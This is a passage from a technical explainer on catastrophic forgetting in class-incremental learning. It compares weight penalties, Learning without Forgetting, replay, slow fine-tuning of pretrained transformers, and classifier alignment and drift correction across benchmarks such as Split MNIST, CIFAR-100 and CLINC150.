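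Learning without Forgetting instead keeps the network's outputs on the new images close to those of the saved copy described in the first section. Van de Ven and Tolias weighted the loss for matching the copy and the loss on the new labels by the number of tasks so far, so on the fifth task the new labels counted for one-fifth of the total and matching the copy for four-fifths.

Hsu and colleagues compared these methods on Split MNIST, taking the Learning without Forgetting scores from van de Ven and Tolias.

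| Method | Task known | Task not known |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning (Adam) | 93.5% | 19.7% |
| L2 penalty | 98.2% | 22.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.7% | 19.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 24.2% |
| Joint training | 99.5% | 97.5% |

All three methods removed most of the errors caused by forgetting when the task was known, but none gained even 5 points without the task label. Hsu and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths for elastic weight consolidation and reported the best result, so a poor choice of $\lambda$ is unlikely to explain the 19.8%.

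In the CIFAR-100 results of Masana and colleagues given earlier, elastic weight consolidation scored 13.1% and three other weight penalties scored up to 14.0%. All four fell between the proper baseline, fine-tuning with the old classes' output weights held fixed (10.1%), and the completely frozen network (14.4%), a range of about 4 points. Learning without Forgetting scored 30.2%, and joint training reached 66.3%.

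The failure appears after only two tasks. At that point, elastic weight consolidation had an average accuracy of 39.8%, against 38.2% for the baseline. Both are close to the 40% that a network would average with 80% accuracy on its newest task and zero on the other.

Masana and colleagues may not have found the penalty strengths $\lambda$ that give the best final accuracy, because they chose each one as the tasks arrived, using only the current task's data. They first measured how well plain fine-tuning could learn the new task and then looked for a suitable trade-off between stability and plasticity. A practitioner would have to choose $\lambda$ the same way.

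Learning without Forgetting is the partial exception. It closed about 36% of the gap between the baseline and joint training on CIFAR-100, but only about 6% on Split MNIST. The method can preserve the old network's behaviour only on images of the new classes, and photographs of new objects may stand in for old photographs better than one pair of digits stands in for another.

Lesort and colleagues found the same gap between the two settings when the tasks looked very different. Their network learned ten handwritten digits, then ten kinds of clothing, then ten Japanese characters. Elastic weight consolidation and orthogonal gradient descent, which keeps updates at right angles to stored gradients, clearly helped when the task was known, but were hardly better than fine-tuning when the network had to choose among all 30 classes. However, the researchers tuned the penalty strengths for the known-task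 setting and reused them in the other, so this is weaker evidence than the Split MNIST result.

### Why weight penalties fail with a shared output layer

The penalties protect old knowledge. On Split CIFAR-10, Hidekel and Raviv measured 88.4% accuracy and only 1.2 points of forgetting for elastic weight consolidation when each task had its own outputs. Accuracy was 18.7% when all tasks shared one output layer.

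Hidekel and Raviv found that the method protects the right weights. On Split MNIST, they calculated how strongly each weight affects the few output patterns that account for most forgetting, and this influence had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the weight's importance score. Yet when the network trained on a new task, the penalty reduced the squared change along those patterns by only about half, and reduced all other changes by nearly as much.

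They blame the penalty's form, which adds up a separate cost for changing each weight. Suppose an old output is the sum of two equally important weights, $w_1 + w_2$. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 changes it by 2, yet the penalty is the same in both cases. It therefore slows learning in general without distinguishing harmful combinations of changes from harmless ones.

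A simpler cause may also contribute. If the softmax leaves out classes that have not yet arrived, their output weights do not affect the old loss, so elastic weight consolidation gives them an importance of zero. The new classes' weight vectors can then grow without penalty, even when this raises those classes' scores on old images. An L2 penalty restrains this growth, which might explain why it scores slightly higher on Split MNIST.

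Hidekel and Raviv argue that a method must protect the network's outputs rather than its weights. Their penalty on output changes reached 77.9% on Split MNIST, and a version of Learning without Forgetting reached 80.3%. But both methods used stored images from the old tasks and elastic weight consolidation did not, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from protecting outputs and how much from having old images. With stored images, a penalty on all ten outputs also keeps the new classes' scores low on old inputs, the condition that Lesort and colleagues found missing.

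Methods that protect directions rather than individual weights have had mixed results. GPM blocks updates along the directions that mattered most in old training. Hidekel and Raviv tested it on ten tasks of CIFAR-100 with a frozen pretrained feature extractor, and it scored about 10%, no better than elastic weight consolidation. But OWM, described earlier, reached 95.8% on Split MNIST without storing any images. It confines updates to directions old inputs do not use.

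OWM is the clearest counterexample to the claim that protection alone must fail, since it can keep the new classes' scores low on old images. But it needs directions that the old inputs don't use, and the four-input example has none because the two old inputs already span the plane. Photographs probably leave fewer free directions than digits, which would fit OWM's much lower score on CIFAR-100.

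### What replay changes

Replay has a far larger effect than any of the weight penalties. Hsu and colleagues reached 90.8% accuracy on Split MNIST using simple rehearsal with about 1,100 stored digits, less than 2% of the training images. When they compressed the images to fit 4,400 into the same space, accuracy rose to 95.6%, 2 points below joint training.

Like a weight penalty, replay adds a second term to the new-task loss:

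$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + L_{\text{stored}}(\theta).$$

$L_{\text{stored}}$ is the ordinary loss on real images from the old classes, with the new classes among the possible answers, so it trains the network to score the correct old class above the new ones on those images. No choice of $\lambda$ can add this comparison to a weight penalty.

Replay acts on all three suspected causes of the collapse at once, so the improvement it brings does not show that the missing comparison between old and new digits was the cause. When a stored zero appears in a batch, the update raises the score for 0 and lowers the scores for the new digits, which counteracts the downward push on old outputs. The update also changes the shared layers in ways that keep their features useful for zeros. And because zeros and eights now appear together, the network can reduce its loss by learning what distinguishes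 them.

Combining replay with freezing separates the effects a little. With 2,000 stored images and a frozen feature extractor, the CIFAR-100 network of Masana and colleagues reached only 11.3%, compared with 37.9% when the extractor could keep learning. Most of replay's benefit in that test therefore depended on letting the features change. But freezing also stops the network from learning features for new classes, so the difference does not measure how well replay protects old ones.

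Adding stability can reduce accuracy when stored images are available. With the same 2,000 images, adding Learning without Forgetting lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 30.8%, adding elastic weight consolidation lowered it to 28.1%, and three other weight penalties lowered it to between 18.5% and 22.7%. This did not happen in every setting. Elastic weight consolidation worked much better with stored images when the first task had 50 classes, and it was among the better methods on the face photographs.

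### How much replay each part of the network needs

Protecting a network's features takes less replay than correcting its outputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, varied the number of stored images on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. They measured forgetting with the network's own outputs and with linear probes. Small buffers prevented most of the loss that probes detect. The loss in the network's own accuracy shrank much more slowly as the buffer grew, and the gap between the two measures closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

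Lanzillotta and colleagues tracked the average features of each class within the subspace that separates the current training classes. Without replay, the old classes' averages had almost no component left in that subspace shortly after a new task began, just like those of classes the network had not yet learned. They also proved that any amount of replay preserves some separation between old classes in the long run. The proof assumes that replayed classes are a mixture of fully learned and fully forgotten ones, and the guaranteed separation can be very small when the buffer is small.

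They argue that the outputs recover slowly because a few stored images make a class look less varied than it is. After long training, the features of these images cluster tightly around their average, while those of other images from the class remain spread out. Many different boundaries then classify all the stored images correctly, but most of them put some of the class's other images on the wrong side.

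Lanzillotta and colleagues built a linear classifier for Tiny ImageNet from the average and spread of each class's features. Accuracy fell when they estimated the averages from stored images instead of the full data, and it fell sharply when they replaced the true spread with one that was the same in every direction. When they estimated both from stored images, the classifier did worse than the network's own output layer. Poor estimates of the average and spread can therefore keep accuracy low even when the features still separate the classes.

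Deng and colleagues found two separable effects within DER++, the replay method that stores the network's scores with each image. The scores for classes learned after the image was stored mainly affect the balance between tasks. Over 20 runs on CIFAR-100, matching these scores raised accuracy on the older tasks by 17.8 points and lowered it on the newest by 8.9. This is a trade-off between stability and plasticity, and as described earlier, a single offset applied after training recovers most of the benefit.

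The scores for classes that the network already knew when it stored the image help preserve the distinctions among those classes. Swapping these scores among the wrong classes of the same task lowered task-known accuracy by 12.4 points, while no longer matching the scores for later classes raised it by 5.0 points. Replay therefore has to preserve distinctions among old classes as well as the balance between old and new.

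Equal replay also does not protect all classes equally. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) examined 1,200 training steps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, each adding a new group of classes. They stored the same share of images from every old class, between 8% and 40%, and measured forgetting as the fraction of its initial accuracy that each class lost. The average gap between the most and least forgotten class was between 0.55 and 0.71, depending on the benchmark and step. For example, the gap is 0.6 if one class loses 10% of its initial accuracy and another loses 70%. The average gap between the more forgotten half of the classes and the less forgotten half was 0.25 to 0.28.

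Tamajo and colleagues then tried to use gradients in the output layer to predict which classes would be forgotten most. The best predictor was how much the gradient from a class's stored images differed from the gradient its full training data would have given. Its rank correlation with forgetting averaged 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny ImageNet. The pressure of new classes on an old class's output weights was the second-best predictor, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100.

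This second result suggests that the push on old outputs continues during replay. But most of its predictive power overlapped with that of the first measure, and its average correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.30 once the researchers controlled for the other measures. They did not measure gradients in the hidden layers, so they could not compare the push with overwriting there. The strongest predictor also has no counterpart in sequential fine-tuning, because no images are stored that could misrepresent a class. The collapse without replay may therefore not have the same cause as the limits of replay.

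### Where the trade-off stops explaining the collapse

Excess plasticity explains much of the accuracy a network loses within its old tasks. On CIFAR-100, when the network was told which task each image belonged to, Learning without Forgetting doubled the final accuracy of fine-tuning, from 38.3% to 76.6%. A network of fixed size can evidently retain ten such tasks with little conflict between them if training limits how much it changes.

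The trade-off between stability and plasticity explains much less of the class-incremental collapse. If too much plasticity were the main cause, accuracy should rise substantially at some point between fine-tuning and freezing. With weight penalties, accuracy stayed within a few points of the collapsed network's on both Split MNIST and CIFAR-100. OWM can protect old classes on simple images without old data, but it does so by keeping new classes' scores low on old inputs, which goes beyond preserving the old task.

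Learning without Forgetting leaves almost no within-task forgetting on CIFAR-100. A better balance between stability and plasticity could therefore achieve little more there, and a stronger penalty could hardly close the remaining gap to joint training.

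## Whether large pretrained models escape the collapse

Most of the networks described so far learned their features from scratch, on a few classes at a time. People usually fine-tune a model pretrained on millions of images or a large body of text instead. If such a model also collapses, severe forgetting is inherent to adding classes; otherwise, much of the earlier evidence may apply only to networks with weak features.

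A little pretraining does not prevent the collapse. Van de Ven and colleagues used frozen layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, and their network still ended at 7.7% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100.

### Slowing down the feature extractor

In *SLCA* (2023), Zhang, Wang and colleagues changed the common view of fine-tuning pretrained models. They took a vision transformer pretrained to sort 14 million ImageNet photographs into 21,841 categories and fine-tuned it on four datasets, each split into ten tasks. The datasets were CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other unusual images of 200 ImageNet classes), one of 200 bird species and one of 196 types of car.

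Earlier studies fine-tuned this model with a learning rate of 0.005 for every layer and found that it did badly. Zhang and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.0001 for the feature extractor and raised it to 0.01 for the output layer.

| Training on the ten tasks | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers at the same rate | 41.8% | 27.0% | 40.0% | 27.6% |
| Output layer only | 63.8% | 34.6% | 60.4% | 24.5% |
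| All layers, slower feature extractor | 88.9% | 71.8% | 68.1% | 49.7% |
| The same, with classifier alignment | 91.5% | 77.0% | 84.7% | 67.7% |
| Joint training | 93.2% | 79.6% | 88.0% | 80.3% |

On CIFAR-100, the lower learning rate alone more than doubled the accuracy of sequential fine-tuning and brought it within 4.4 points of joint training. The lower rate barely changed the accuracy of joint training, so the benefit is specific to learning in sequence.

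Zhang and colleagues train only the current task's output weights, so these scores don't measure completely unprotected fine-tuning. The fair comparison is with the networks that Masana and colleagues trained from scratch while also leaving the old output weights unchanged. Those networks ended at 10.1% when their features kept training and 14.4% when the features were frozen. The pretrained model's 41.8% and 63.8% are far higher, although the first figure varied by about 14 points between runs.

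With the lower learning rate, a linear probe over all the classes after the tenth task nearly matched joint training of the whole network in accuracy. Probe accuracy also tended to rise over the tasks. The features had therefore improved during the sequence, and the remaining problem was mostly in the output layer. That problem was much larger for birds and cars, where the classes look alike and a small error in a weight vector matters more.

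In *SLCA++*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain the effect by dividing the gradient into three parts, which serve the new task, the old tasks and the general knowledge from pretraining. They argue that pretraining supplies the last two implicitly, and that a high learning rate lets the new-task part outweigh them. But the learning rate multiplies all three parts by the same factor, so this is more a description of the result than an explanation.

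The curvature formula given earlier suggests a simpler reason: the damage to an old task grows with the square of the weight change. If a learning rate 50 times lower makes the weight change 50 times smaller, the damage is 2,500 times smaller, while the change in the outputs for the new task is only 50 times smaller. This tradeoff suits a pretrained model because its features need little change. A network that starts from random weights would hardly learn anything at that rate.

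Methods designed to prevent forgetting add little when the feature layers are trained at a low learning rate. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning alone at that rate reached 88.9%, compared with 89.3% for elastic weight consolidation and 88.0% for Learning without Forgetting. The replay methods DER++ and BiC, which both stored 1,000 images, reached 84.5% and 88.5%. But replay helped with the cars, where BiC scored 63.1% and fine-tuning 49.7%, as one would expect if the output layer was the weak point there.

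### Correcting the output layer from stored statistics

Classifier alignment retrains the output layer without any old images. It works in three steps.

1. After each task, record the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features of every new class. The covariance describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together.
2. Draw 256 artificial feature vectors for every class seen so far from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance.
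3. Train the output layer on these vectors, with all the classes as possible answers.

The full version divides the logits $z$ by their overall length before the softmax:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

Training then cannot reduce the loss just by making every score larger, which would otherwise make the output layer overconfident.

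This is replay of features instead of images, so the 91.5% in the table is not a score for sequential fine-tuning as defined here. The memory it needs can also be large. This transformer's feature vector has 768 numbers, so a full covariance matrix has about 590,000, as many as 192 CIFAR-100 images. Keeping only the variance of each feature cuts the total to 1,536 numbers per class, half as many as in one image, and lowers the score by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on ImageNet-R.

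The alignment results bear on the view that the network never learned to tell old classes from new. The feature extractor never saw images from two tasks together, yet its features separated the classes well once the output layer had trained on all of them. With good pretrained features, the lack of comparisons between tasks evidently harmed the output layer much more than the features. But networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 lost 10 to 15 points of accuracy when their features were trained only within tasks.

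### When the stored statistics go out of date

The stored means and covariances describe the features at the time of storage. Every later task changes the feature extractor, so the statistics gradually stop matching the features the network produces for old images.

Suppose that along one direction in feature space an old class has a mean of 0 and a new class a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary, at 2, misclassifies about 2% of each class. Further training then moves the old class's mean to 1.5. An output layer retrained on the stale mean of 0 keeps its boundary at 2 and now misclassifies about 31% of the old class. Retrained on the correct mean, it would move the boundary to 2.75 and misclassify about 11% of each class. Updating the statistics therefore repairs much of the harm but cannot restore the distance between the classes.

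Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning*, estimate how far each old mean has moved by watching the new task's images. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. If $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the features of new image $i$ before and after training on the new task, their estimate is

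$$\mu'_c = \mu_c + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(h'_i - h_i)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - \mu_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

New images whose features lie close to the old class's mean get the most weight. For the covariance, a penalty during training instead discourages changes in the shape of each class's cloud of features.

On ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, their baseline scored 79.4%. Correcting the means raised this to 80.8%, constraining the covariances to 80.7%, and doing both to 81.6%. Both corrections also involved retraining the output layer, which probably explains part of the gain, so drift may have lowered this model's score very little.

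Their full method's score also drops surprisingly little as the number of tasks grows. On ImageNet-R, it scored 83.4% with five tasks and 79.4% with twenty. The score of a network that kept only its newest task would fall by three-quarters over the same range.

Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, found larger effects. After each task they pass the new images through the old and the new feature extractor and fit a matrix $A$ that turns the old features into the new ones. They then apply it to the stored statistics of every old class:

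$$\mu_c \leftarrow A\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_c \leftarrow A\,\Sigma_c A^{\top}.$$

A second version combines the matrix with a small neural network, so the map can be slightly nonlinear. The table shows final accuracy for a transformer with the same design and supervised ImageNet pretraining as the one in *SLCA*.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without drift correction | 83.1% | 68.6% | 76.6% | 54.5% |
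| Linear map | 87.5% | 76.9% | 71.5% | 46.8% |
| Slightly nonlinear map | 88.7% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 74.1% |
| The same, with distillation and extra unlabelled images | 91.5% | 80.0% | 87.2% | 80.5% |
| Joint training | 93.6% | 82.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |

The linear map lowered scores on the bird and car datasets, which provide only about 600 and 800 images per task. That is very few for fitting a 768-by-768 matrix. Adding unlabelled images from other sources raised the map's score on cars from 46.8% to 73.0%, so the main problem was probably a shortage of data.

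Preventing drift can also work better than correcting it. Distillation here kept the features of new images close to their previous values. It scored 86.8% on birds without a map to correct drift, and the full method added less than half a point. On ImageNet-R, the full method scored 6 points higher than distillation alone. Across the four datasets and two pretrained models that Rao and colleagues tested, the full method scored from 3.3 points below joint training to half a point above it.

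### How much depends on the training recipe

Because the learning rate can more than double a pretrained model's final accuracy, a single figure for its forgetting means little without that rate.

*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) had already shown that a well-chosen learning rate schedule, batch size and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) could limit forgetting better than much more complex methods.

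Freezing a layer is the extreme case of a low learning rate. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five methods for preventing forgetting while varying how many blocks of a ResNet-18 were trainable, from only the last to all eight. Forgetting generally rose as more blocks were trained. The ranking of the methods also changed with the number of trainable blocks. The average rank correlation between settings, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across five datasets.

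This result is a reason for caution about comparisons, not evidence about pretrained models. The network started from random weights, so its frozen blocks were untrained, and the experimenters supplied the task identity at test time. Iordache and colleagues also left out plain fine-tuning and used the same settings at every depth, which may account for some of the changes in rank.

### Language models that gain new classes

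The clearest test of a pretrained model without any protection against forgetting comes from text. In *Learn or Recall?*, Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights, on CLINC150 and FewRel. CLINC150 is a set of requests to a digital assistant with 150 possible intentions, which were introduced over 15 successive tasks. In FewRel, the model must name the relation between two things in a sentence.

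Accuracy on CLINC150 fell from about 98% after the first task to 9.3% after the last. A model that classified only the ten newest intents correctly would score 6.7%, so the pretrained model had collapsed almost as completely as a small one. Zheng, Qiu and Ma then varied which parts of the model could train. All rows except the first and last use a cosine output layer, which ignores the length of the class vectors.

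| What trains | CLINC150 | FewRel |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, ordinary output layer | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Everything | 6.0% | 11.4% |
| The output layer only | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Everything except old class vectors | 64.3% | 33.5% |
| New class vectors only | 62.7% | 33.6% |
| New class vectors only, after full fine-tuning on the first task | 76.0% | 46.1% |
| The same, with outputs for future classes present from the start | 84.5% | 62.0% |
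| Linear probe after fine-tuning everything | 91.1% | 77.4% |

Freezing the whole language model did nothing to prevent the collapse as long as the old class vectors could still move. Masana and colleagues had found the same with a small image network. Fixing the old vectors raised the language model's accuracy to 64%, but it had barely helped the image network, whose features were still being learned from scratch. Pretraining keeps the features usable, but it doesn't stop training on new classes from shifting the old classes' outputs.

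Fixing the old vectors was also not enough on its own. With an ordinary output layer, the 76.0% in the table dropped to 19.1%, presumably because longer vectors gave the new classes higher scores. The gain from adding the future outputs early fits the missing-comparison view, because training on the first classes can then teach the model to score later ones low on old inputs. However, this requires knowing in advance how many tasks will come.

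The probe's 91.1% accuracy is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it looks. Probe accuracy on CLINC150 was also high after sequential fine-tuning for transformers that started from random weights, so the intentions must be easy to separate with almost any features. FewRel is more informative because pretraining made a considerable difference there. Probe accuracy rose from 52.2% before the sequence to 77.4% after it, so fine-tuning had improved the features even though the accuracy of the model's own answers collapsed.

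*Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension* (Zhang, de La Chevasnerie and Fabre, 2025) describes a milder case from a company's data. The researchers had a French language model that marked people, places and organisations in speech transcripts. They then trained it on a smaller dataset with many phone numbers, email addresses, bank account numbers and customer identifiers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of entities the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

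| Model | Places | People | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extension | 63.1 | 62.0 | 83.6 |
| After fine-tuning on the new data | 42.2 | 53.9 | 79.0 |
| The same, with the three old class vectors frozen | 60.3 | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Joint training | 62.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 |

Forgetting was worst for places, probably because spoken addresses contain street numbers and postcodes that resemble the new entities. Freezing the old class vectors recovered most of the lost performance. It also left the features of places much less distorted, which suggests that changes in the vectors had been shifting the features too.

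The scores stayed far above zero, but this test was easier than CLINC150. The model took one step instead of fourteen, and the new data included a few labelled people, places and organisations, which acted as a small amount of replay. The largest model Zheng, Qiu and Ma tested had about 1.2 billion weights. Neither study establishes how today's far larger language models would behave with a growing list of labels.

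### Overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes

A pretrained model may do well on old classes because it learned them during pretraining. The classes of ImageNet-R, for example, all come from ImageNet. Wu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining also helps in this way on CIFAR-100 and the bird dataset, because a rival method that adapts the features only during the first task does very well on both.

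Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough measure of this. They applied basic classifier alignment, without logit scaling, to features frozen after pretraining and to features trained slowly during the sequence. On the bird benchmark, the frozen features reached 82.7% and the slowly trained ones 83.2%. The pretrained features already contained almost everything the model needed, so this benchmark is a very weak test of whether the model can retain what it learns during the sequence.

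The objection is weaker for CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and cars, where slow training added 15, 24 and 13 points. The model must have acquired those gains during the ten tasks and kept them. But some of the gain on ImageNet-R may come from learning about paintings and sketches in general, which a later task can teach just as well as an earlier one. Fine-tuning helped the absent classes in a similar way in Mai and colleagues' experiment.

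A pretrained model can largely avoid the collapse even if it never saw class labels during pretraining. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a transformer pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images. It scored 28.0% on CIFAR-100 when all layers had the same learning rate and 81.5% when the feature extractor had a lower one, compared with 89.1% for joint training. However, the model had still seen many similar photographs during pretraining. A clean test would remove all images of the test classes from the pretraining data and then repeat the sequence.

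### What a low learning rate costs

On CIFAR-100, the slow model nearly matches joint training, so the other objection, that slow learning avoids forgetting by avoiding learning, is hard to sustain there. But the method depends on features that need little adjustment. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of pretraining without labels, MoCo v3 and MAE, that led to similar accuracy under joint training. MoCo v3 did far better in sequential training at the low learning rate. Its features had changed much less during joint training, so a slow learner had fewer changes to make.

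Language models show a similar limit. A BERT model frozen after brief fine-tuning had an F1 score of 67 on OntoNotes5, a standard named-entity dataset, compared with 4 for plain sequential fine-tuning. On Few-NERD, which has much finer categories such as airports and hotels, the frozen model scored only 28. Zheng, Qiu and Ma suggest that pretraining may not have covered such distinctions, so the model would have had to learn them afterwards.

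Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, directly measured how much slower learning rates can hurt performance, though on a different kind of problem. They trained large pretrained models to control a robot arm on one task after another, using reinforcement learning and LoRA. With plain sequential fine-tuning, success on earlier tasks fell by at most 1 percentage point across three benchmarks. When they gave the layers different learning rates, as in *SLCA*, average success at the end fell from 81.2% to 69.9% on one benchmark and from 93.2% to 84.1% on another. The slower rates mainly held back new learning, because there was hardly any forgetting to prevent.

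Forgetting rose significantly when Hu and colleagues removed any one of three ingredients: the large pretrained model, LoRA, or reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. But their result does not show that reinforcement learning would prevent the class-incremental collapse, because a written instruction specifies each task and all the tasks use the same set of movements. New tasks therefore add no outputs that compete with the old ones, and the model never has to infer which task an input belongs to.
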